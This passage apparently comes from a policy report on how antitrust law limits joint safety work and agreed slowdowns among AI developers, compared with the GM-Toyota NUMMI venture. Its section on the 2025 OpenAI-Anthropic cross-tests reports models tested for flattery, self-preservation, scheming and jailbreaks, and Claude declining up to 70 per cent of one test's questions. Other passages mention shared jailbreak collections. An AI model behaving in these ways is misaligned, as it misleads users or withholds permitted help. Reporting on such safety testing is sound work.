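| Midsize models on sale | 24 | 37 |
| Share of new car sales in these three classes | about 58% | more than 77% |
| Herfindahl index for US car manufacturing | 2,455 (1983) | 1,959 |

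Foreign carmakers had also moved production to North America. In 1984 they had two plants in the United States, one of which made trucks. By 1992 Japanese and European companies were running 14 car assembly plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Japan still limited its car exports, but in recent years it had shipped fewer cars than the limit allowed.

The Herfindahl index had fallen by about 500 points. The FTC noted that a full merger of GM and Toyota in 1983 would have added less than that, about 480 points across all cars. The index was still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market at the time.

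The ordinary index also leaves out partial ownership, which was widespread. GM owned 38 per cent of Isuzu and 5.3 per cent of Suzuki, and Ford owned 25 per cent of Mazda. Ford and Mazda had a joint plant in Michigan, GM and Suzuki had one in Ontario, and Chrysler was developing cars with Mitsubishi. A modified index that included these links would have been higher than 1,959.

Bailey predicted in 1984 that other carmakers would copy the venture. In 1993 GM and Toyota argued that they should be released from the limits on what they could tell each other, because the partnerships that followed theirs had no comparable limits. The FTC accepted that the limits could raise NUMMI's costs and slow its response to competitors. It also thought that the number of new plants and models made it unlikely that the venture would give its parents power over prices. The FTC could have treated the other partnerships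 as a reason to keep the limits, because rivals with many joint projects have more opportunities to coordinate.

The FTC also had to consider its original fear that GM would stop developing small cars. The main evidence against this was Saturn, a division GM had founded in 1985. Saturn started production in 1990 and accounted for almost 8 per cent of GM's sales by 1992. The FTC is sometimes sceptical of a firm's good conduct after a deal, because the firm can change its conduct once it is free to. But GM had spent more than $2 billion on the Saturn plant and about as much on marketing, and the FTC thought GM was unlikely to abandon that investment to buy more cars from NUMMI.

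On 29 October 1993 all five commissioners voted to set the order aside. Two wrote separately that the venture's efficiency should not have been a factor in the decision. Mary Azcuenaga pointed out that the expected benefits had not been enough to avoid the order in 1984, so their continuation could hardly justify ending it. She added that firms would otherwise be able to escape an order simply because they found a venture profitable. Deborah Owen thought the FTC did not need to assess the benefits, since changes in the market were reason enough to set the order aside.

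Azcuenaga's argument would apply if the parents of an AI venture asked for more time because their joint tests were useful. The usefulness of the tests would not show that the risk to competition was gone.

Once the FTC had decided to remove the limits on output and duration, it removed the rest. It reasoned that the communications it had restricted were not illegal per se, and that antitrust law would still prohibit collusion. It also ended the requirement to keep logs and file yearly reports, since their only purpose was to help it check compliance. GM and Toyota could then cooperate more closely and had to keep fewer records of what they told each other.

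### The plant after 1993

NUMMI continued for more than 16 years after the order ended. By the 2004 symposium, it had built over five million vehicles and was making compact pickups for Toyota and the Vibe for GM's Pontiac brand. Fenton told the symposium that the "parade of horribles" critics had predicted, including the loss of GM as an American competitor, had not happened. She said Toyota would have six US plants by the end of the following year.

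GM's position was weaker than this account suggests. Kwoka (2009) noted that the company had sold half of all cars in the United States in 1965. By 2008 its share had halved, after falling by about one percentage point a year. The drop between 1984 and 1992 was slightly faster, at about 1.2 points a year. One plant in California is unlikely to have caused such a long decline, and the FTC's order probably had little to do with it either. Yet the decline is one of the main reasons the market looked less concentrated in 1993.

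GM stopped production at Fremont in 2009, during its restructuring. Toyota ran the plant alone for some months, and the last Corolla left the line in 2010. About 4,700 people lost their jobs. California officials had pressed Toyota to stay, and Toyota said it had committed $250 million to support the workers. The venture had lasted a little over 25 years, more than twice its original term, and it ended because GM was in financial trouble and Toyota decided not to continue alone.

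### Were the limits obeyed, effective or unnecessary?

The evidence that GM and Toyota obeyed the limits is fairly good for output but weaker for information. GM's purchases averaged less than half of the cap, and the FTC mentioned no violations when it set the order aside. But the FTC did not discuss what the parents' logs contained. Pertschuk had warned that some conversations would go unrecorded, and nothing published since rules that out.

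There is much less reason to believe that the limits prevented harm. If GM wanted only about half of the 250,000 cars that the cap allowed it to take from NUMMI, the cap can hardly explain why GM kept making its own small cars. The end date could have had more influence. GM founded Saturn the year after the order became final, when it expected the supply of joint cars to stop in 1996, which gave it a reason to develop a replacement. It also had other reasons, such as growing competition from Japan, and there is no public evidence of how much the end date mattered. The rules on information may have prevented some coordination, but the only recorded effects are the costs the parents complained about.

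The limits may also have been unnecessary. GM and Toyota worked together without them for more than 15 years, from October 1993 until GM left in 2009, and neither Fenton nor Quality Magazine reported any collusion. That is some evidence that the venture was safe in a market with 42 subcompact models and many foreign-owned plants. It is weak evidence about 1984, when GM had 44 per cent of sales and Japan's export restraint was holding back GM's main competitors. The FTC concluded in 1993 that changed conditions had "eliminated" the need for the limits, and did not suggest that the need had never existed.

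A lack of reported collusion is also weak evidence that the limits worked when few people have looked for it. In its 1993 decision, the FTC compared market shares, models and factories but did not examine whether the venture had affected prices. No published study appears to have done so since. Such a study would have to separate the venture's effect on prices from the effects of new competitors, changes in Japan's export limits and GM's long decline.

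Sales figures are also inconclusive. Total US car sales fell from about 10.4 million in 1984 to 9.5 million in 1992, while sales of subcompact, compact and midsize cars rose from roughly 6 million to 7.3 million. This increase fits the FTC majority's forecast that the venture would increase the supply of small cars. However, NUMMI's yearly production for GM equaled only about a tenth of the increase, and some of the NUMMI cars probably replaced others GM would have sold.

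The case offers no evidence on whether GM and Toyota would have closed a successful plant on the agreed date. They had accepted a twelve-year limit in their memorandum before the FTC imposed one, but after less than nine years of production they asked the FTC to release them from the limit. The FTC agreed four months later.

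## What may competing AI developers do together under competition law?

US law lets competing AI developers share threat data and build safety tests together, as long as they keep prices, product plans and similar information out of the project. An agreement to slow development is much riskier, because a court could condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer. US law does not require a joint venture to have an output cap or an end date. European law sets market-share ceilings and time limits for some joint projects, but no ceilings on output.

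### Agreements under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", which the Supreme Court has read as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. A plaintiff must prove an agreement between two or more companies, so a company that delays a model on its own does not violate section 1.

Any company may decide alone to delay training a model or to limit how it uses one. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making the next generation more capable. If Anthropic had promised OpenAI that it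 would delay on condition that OpenAI did the same, the same delay would have been an agreement between competitors.

If the agreement is not illegal per se, the court applies the rule of reason in three steps, which the Supreme Court restated in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies must then show that it benefits competition, for example through a better or cheaper product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the benefit with less harm. The biology-test venture's limits would probably help its parent companies most at this last step, because a project limited to one set of tests, 1,000 chips and 24 months would be hard to make much less restrictive.

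Companies that lose an antitrust suit may owe private plaintiffs three times the damage they caused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) adds that class actions could follow and that state attorneys general can sue even when federal agencies choose not to.

### Notification and advance letters

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, whether or not the companies notify anyone. If the companies notify the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing, the Act also limits a successful plaintiff to actual damages, plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages.

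The notice must name the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a general description. The parties must also report changes in membership. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, filed a notice on 16 May 2025 to keep its protection after its membership changed, according to PolicyRisk's *MLCommons Updates Global Team for Antitrust Collaboration Protection* (2025).

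Filing a notice does not amount to approval, so agencies and private plaintiffs can still sue to stop the venture. The lower damages apply only to conduct within the scope of the notice. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the project does not reasonably require. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict the parents' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect proprietary information they have contributed. A joint test could therefore qualify, but a promise by each parent to stop training larger models would not. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by a US law firm, describes the protection as only partial.

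The Act sets no limit on a venture's market share, output or duration. It also gives companies some reason to describe their project broadly, because a broad notice covers more conduct than a narrow one. That incentive discourages a tight scope clause.

Companies can describe a plan to the DOJ before carrying it out and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs, and the agencies can later change their positions.

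A letter covers only the conduct the companies described, so it suits a venture with a fixed subject, cap and end date better than open-ended cooperation. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the procedure well suited to AI safety, and another asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A slow review could take up much of the time in which a 24-month venture's tests were useful.

### Guidance since 2024

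The agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in December 2024, which ended the safe harbours for collaborations with small market shares and for research collaborations that had at least three independent rivals. The underlying statutes and court decisions still apply, but companies no longer have an official document that summarises them.

In 2026 the FTC and DOJ opened a joint public inquiry into possible new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies in May to cover AI safety and security specifically. Felstead says that several submissions raised similar concerns. He wants any new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason could apply to an agreed pause.

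Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's Antitrust Division, indicated in September that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. The department does not seem to have issued new guidelines since then, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still publishing experts' requests for them on 17 November.

### European market-share ceilings

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Because it mentions technical development, the article is especially relevant to an agreement between developers to slow AI development.

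An agreement is nevertheless lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies normally assess for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions. A block exemption makes this easier by treating a whole category of agreements as meeting them.

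The European Commission adopted two block exemptions for such cooperation in 2023. Regulation 2023/1066 covers joint research and development, and Regulation 2023/1067 covers specialisation, in which companies divide production between them or produce jointly.

| | Research and development | Specialisation and joint production |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on competitors' combined market share | 25% | 20% |
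| Time limit for an agreement | The length of the research, plus seven years from first sale if the parties exploit the results jointly | None while the share stays within the ceiling |
| Protection after the time limit | Continues while the share is no more than 25% | Not applicable |
| If the share later exceeds the ceiling | No effect before the time limit; after it, protection lasts two more calendar years | Protection lasts two more calendar years |
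| Expiry of the regulation itself | 30 June 2035 | 30 June 2035 |

The research ceiling applies to the parties' combined share of the market for existing products that the joint work could improve or replace. If three developers with 12, 9 and 6 per cent of a market agreed to build a better model together, their combined share of 27 per cent would exceed it. For the biology-test venture, the relevant market would probably be existing tests rather than AI models. If there were no existing tests that the new ones could improve or replace, the parents would not count as competitors for this purpose, and the ceiling would not apply at the start.

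Both regulations also restrict what an agreement may contain. Parties to joint research may not prevent each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work has ended. Competitors generally may not agree to limit output, but parties that make something jointly may set the capacity and production volume of the joint operation. Similarly, the GM-Toyota order capped the joint plant's production for GM but did not limit production at GM's other plants. GM and Toyota would still have failed the European market-share test for joint production, because together they had about 30 per cent of US subcompact sales.

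A venture above the ceiling may still be legal, but its parents have to show that it meets the four general conditions. An exemption from the US Congress would not change European law, so developers whose agreement affected competition in Europe would have to comply with both systems.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing threat data carries the least legal risk. The data could include a prompt that defeats safeguards, a weakness in a type of model, or the methods of a group trying to steal models. Mondaq compares such exchanges to those in the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats. A developer would still need to remove details that reveal its customers or release dates.

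The remaining dispute is whether uncertainty deters companies from sharing. A bill summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), claims that it does, but gives no example of companies abandoning a project for this reason. The lack of examples does not settle the question, because it is hard for outsiders to observe how cautious company lawyers are.

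Building common tests should also be lawful in most cases, since the rule of reason applies and the parents can limit damages by notifying the agencies. The risk rises if the test starts to control access to the market. For example, if large customers bought only models that had passed it, the three parents could disadvantage a smaller developer by refusing to test its model or by designing the test around their own models. Mondaq advises companies to adopt rules on who may participate and to check whether the project could exclude competitors. A scope clause would not prevent this harm, because the parents could exclude a rival even if they worked only on biology tests.

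Agreements on release conditions are harder to classify. Holland & Knight give the example of a checkpoint for models that can exploit software flaws by themselves. Once a model's success rate reached a certain level, its developer would have to complete agreed safety checks before developing or deploying it further. The developers could present this as a quality standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason, but a plaintiff could call it an agreement to keep products off the market. The planned standards body of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face the same question if its rules controlled when members could release models.

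Felstead considers an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders any pause. He finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement between the developers. But if one company's failed test also stops work at the others, the contracts together still restrict output. Developers could reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on how to run the test and publish its results, and deciding separately about release, but they would lose the assurance that competitors will wait.

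An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk of the four. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about television rights to college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily hold that agreements between competitors to limit output are illegal per se. Holland & Knight mention slowing development through limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. Unlike a cap on a joint test venture, these limits would restrict how the developers make their own products.

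The features that would make a pause effective would also make it easier to challenge in court. Developers would want firm commitments, notice of failed tests, proof that competitors had stopped, and penalties for those that had not. In Felstead's view, each of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prove but would give developers less reason to trust each other.

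In the football case, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. It still found a violation. Developers could argue by analogy that a pause needs cooperation to work. The analogy is weak, because teams cooperate to create a product that none could offer alone, while each developer can already sell its own models.

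Even under the rule of reason, the developers might not be able to use safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

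Lawyers disagree about how far that decision reaches, and no court has decided the question for AI. The decision clearly rules out the argument that competition is too dangerous for an industry, but companies can still argue that a joint project gives buyers a better product. A common test could help buyers compare the safety of models, a benefit that competition law recognises. A slowdown, however, mainly benefits people who buy nothing from the developers, and it does so by reducing the competition that section 1 protects. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders.

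### Amodei's call for a waiver

The proposal that started the dispute in September 2026 was less specific than much of the reporting on it. Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would take the first step by itself, placing independent evaluators inside the company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

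Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. In a footnote, which Holland & Knight quote, he explained that this support could mean "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The footnote gives no terms for a waiver.

Reports differ on how broad a waiver the companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow one for coordination on safety measures. Miller describes one that would let developers discuss joint limits on pace. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (October 2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Safety coordination of the kind a narrow waiver would cover is probably already lawful, but section 1 most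 likely forbids a coordinated slowdown.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November with five principles for legislation, none of which is an antitrust waiver. According to Mynavi News, one principle is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The law would impose this delay, so developers would not need to agree on it among themselves.

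### The Banks-Schiff bill

Members of Congress were working on an exemption before Amodei's first essay. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defence bill. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a similar amendment in the Senate, which the Congressional Record printed on 13 July 2026. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

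The sponsors emphasise distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from someone else's. Schiff's office writes that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The office lists Google and the Software Information Industry Association among the bill's supporters. An article on the law and policy website Just Security argues that the bill would also help developers respond to pressure to release models too early.

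The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct. Companies could share information and assistance to deal with certain AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the DOJ in writing. The second exemption goes well beyond sharing threat data, though the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) calls the bill a "narrowly tailored" safe harbour.

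The listed risks include theft by countries such as China, help with biological or other weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people cannot control. Self-improving AI also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms. The bill defines assistance to include hardware, data and staff, so the term could cover everything the parent companies contribute to the biology-test venture.

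Under the bill, companies that received information would have to use it for security purposes and adopt "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. These controls are meant to prevent spillover, but the bill would not require the detailed logs, six-year retention or yearly reports that the FTC imposed on GM and Toyota.

The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so companies could still be sued and would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and, apart from an "insubstantial part", only for the permitted purpose. A developer that fears the cost of a lawsuit more than its outcome would therefore gain less than the word "exemption" suggests.

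According to the sponsors' summary, price fixing, market allocation and boycotts would remain illegal. But the clause in the bill that excludes them from the exemption applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreed delays. Companies that used a delay to raise prices would probably still lose the exemption, because reducing risk would not be their only purpose, though a court would have to decide what their purpose was.

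The July bill is broader than the June amendment in several respects.

| | House amendment, June 2026 | Senate bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct exempted, besides sharing threat data | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who must receive notice of a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division |
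| When the government could override the exemption | If either agency determined that the companies acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | If the companies failed to prove their defence, or the Attorney General showed that their conduct would probably increase overall AI risk |
| Scope clause | A list of AI security risks, including distillation for foreign adversaries | Nearly the same list |
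| Output cap | None | None |
| End date | None | None |

Neither version requires companies to get government approval for a delay or to wait for a reply. They would have to describe the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they could propose a delay of any length. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and competitors might not know that a delay resulted from an agreement.

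Reports conflict on what happened to the exemption in the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, although its headline says only that they "sought" to add one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that the Banks-Schiff proposal had become part of the bill. In either case, the exemption was not yet law. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version of the bill in mid-November, with little time left before the new Congress.

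### Objections to an exemption

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company did not think it needed a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable. The talks were reportedly about cooperation on safety and not a general agreement to slow down, so his view is compatible with Amodei's belief that some other forms of coordination need government help.

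Woodward thought existing law left enough room for coordination on safety, and he offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a specific concern. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was more suspicious of the companies' motives and had compared their requests to "moat-digging".

Two officials from the previous administration also opposed an exemption. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, as saying that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

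These replies are convincing for threat data and joint tests, but they do not resolve the disagreement over an agreed slowdown, which existing law probably does prohibit. Supporters of a slowdown believe that a developer cannot safely wait while its competitors continue. Kanter's answer depends on each company being able to make its own products safe without such an agreement. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how dangerous the race is, which competition law cannot settle.

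Other critics focus on who would benefit. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing and the accompanying regulation would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newer competitors. A joint limit could have that effect if it stopped smaller developers from catching up. A limit that bound only the leaders would give smaller developers more time to catch up, but it would do less to slow the field as a whole.

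An end date would address one objection to the Banks-Schiff bill. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection opposed a statutory exemption partly because new technology could make its rules obsolete. The contributor preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily. If the exemption expired after three years, for example, Congress would have to reconsider it. Congress could also limit each agreed delay to a fixed number of days, after which the companies would have to file a new notice with new evidence of the risk. This would prevent a temporary agreement from continuing indefinitely without review, though it would not show that the first delay was justified.

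## Which limits do AI developers' present arrangements contain?

AI developers' safety arrangements usually limit what the developers cooperate on, but none is publicly known to cap a joint project's output or set a date for it to end. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote more precise limits into a commercial agreement in October 2025, then changed several of them six months later.

### The Frontier Model Forum

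Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it still had those six members (Meserole, 2026). According to the forum's *Our mission*, the members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* calls it "narrowly scoped" and lists three subjects. Members may tell each other about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and about people who try to steal or tamper with models. They may also discuss "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make weapons, attack computer networks or act autonomously.

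Sharing information about flaws and threats carries the least antitrust risk. Sharing information about capabilities carries more, because a developer that warns its rivals that an unreleased model can break into networks also reveals how far its research has got. The forum has not said publicly whether members report on unreleased models, or in how much detail.

The agreement still covers the same three subjects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, but members now use it for more than passing on warnings. The forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum has also used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating how models handle dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could serve either research or an attack. These datasets are the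 closest real counterpart to the biology-test venture, but the forum mentions no limit on the resources used to develop them and no end date for the work.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that three members were also using the forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The companies can argue that this work fits the published scope because distillation breaks their terms of service and is therefore a form of unauthorised access. Detecting distillation also protects their revenue more directly than jailbreak warnings do. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing the same report, adds that the companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share.

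New members of the Frontier Model Forum must promise to fund its safety work for at least three years, according to the forum's *Membership*. The forum specifies no other period. It says that its legal and technical systems keep the exchanges within antitrust law, but it mentions no outside reviewer. Nothing it has published describes logs like those the FTC required of GM and Toyota.

### The 2025 cross-tests

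OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and helping with misuse. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, put the developer's instructions above conflicting ones from users, invented facts or schemed.

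Some of the results were unflattering to the company that published them. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, though it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more errors.

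The companies tested a short list of models in one round, so they had little need for a cap or an end date. The models were already public, which kept most product plans out of the exchange but made the findings less useful. The tests did not cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which it had released about three weeks before the results appeared. The biology-test venture would also have to choose between public and unreleased models. Tests on unreleased models would come early enough to prevent harm but would reveal more to competitors.

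Anthropic also had to enforce a limit on subject matter that summer. At the start of August it cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. It said that OpenAI could still use Claude for safety evaluations. Anthropic could decide this alone because it controls access to its own models, a power that no single parent would have in a jointly owned venture.

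### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release generally, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The founding partners included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, along with Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access.

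Under Glasswing, Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million of free use of its model. Partners could pay for more, so this limited Anthropic's subsidy but not the project's output. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days but set no end date, and it decided who could use the model. In these respects, Anthropic is more like a supplier that picks its customers than a partner in a limited joint venture.

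*The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary by aicentral, points out that the partners also share technical information and best practices. It cites an April article on the website ProMarket, which argued that the arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. A company may normally choose its own customers, so the legal risk depends mostly on what the partners have agreed with Anthropic or with each other. The choice of partners still matters commercially, because a software company outside the group has to look for flaws in its own software with weaker tools.

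### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have launched their planned standards body by early December 2026. The September reports concern a plan, although some of their headlines describe the body as taking shape. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes even the name as tentative.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the authority's intended work. The authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already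 does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

The companies modeled the AI authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and federal law obliges most brokers who deal with the public to join. The AI authority would have no government supervisor, and developers would have no legal obligation to join. Its founders first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

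No report mentions a cap or an end date for the authority. It would cover much more than one set of tests, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page accord has no legal force.

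Most of the promises in the White House's AI accord concern what each company does alone. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text, includes a statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signer is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

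The only joint commitment in the accord is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Two signers could therefore both pass an audit after very different tests.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The signers also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates all set when a duty begins, and none ends the accord. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish, according to *White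 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Each company will choose its own auditor, and the auditor will report to that company's board. Andrew Ferguson, a vice-chair of the task force, attended the December meeting. Officials' presence does not protect companies from antitrust law if their talks on standards turn into an agreement about prices or release dates.

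### Microsoft and OpenAI

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is a commercial arrangement, not a safety one. Microsoft supplies money and computing and receives rights to OpenAI's technology, though the two also compete for customers. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) regards such partnerships as an efficient division of labour between companies with capital and companies that know how to build models. The agreement is useful here because the two companies tried to write contractual limits for a technology whose progress they could not predict.

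Early versions of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had an unusual end condition. Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so Microsoft could have lost access to the most valuable models through a decision from which OpenAI stood to gain.

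The contract also restricted Microsoft's own research. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in November 2025 that it had barred the company from pursuing AGI independently and had limited the size of the models it could train, measured in arithmetic operations. A cap on one competitor's training compute in a contract with another resembles the restrictions that courts treat most severely, but a court would probably consider it part of the licence and apply the rule of reason.

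Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent. Press summaries often describe an agreement that would end when AGI arrived. The actual terms were more complicated:

- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI.
- Its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if AGI came first.
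- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last until then.
- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.
- Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

The companies said that these thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but they published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how soon the thresholds would have restricted anything. The panel solved part of the earlier problem by taking the final decision away from OpenAI's board, but its experts would define AGI by criteria the public had not seen.

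On 27 April 2026 the companies announced another amendment, which made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but kept its 2032 end date. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress, with a cap on the total. aicentral gives the same two end dates.

The amendment therefore kept the 2032 date, but the end of the revenue payments no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI had not declared AGI, so the panel never had to verify it. The companies' announcement did not mention the compute thresholds, and it is unclear whether they still apply. A date is easier to administer than an event that people must define and recognise. But Microsoft and OpenAI can change their dates whenever both agree, which GM and Toyota could not do under the FTC's order.

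### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Subject | Cap | End | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, 2025 | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None published | None published | The forum, whose board consists of members' representatives |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | Safety of named models already on sale | None, but only one round | Finished on publication | Each company tested the other; both published results |
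| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Finding and repairing software flaws | $100 million of free use; none on paid use | None published | Anthropic |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Outside tests, incident reports, auditors | None reported | None reported | Undecided |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Each signer's own controls, plus talks on standards | None | None | An auditor that each company hires, and its board |
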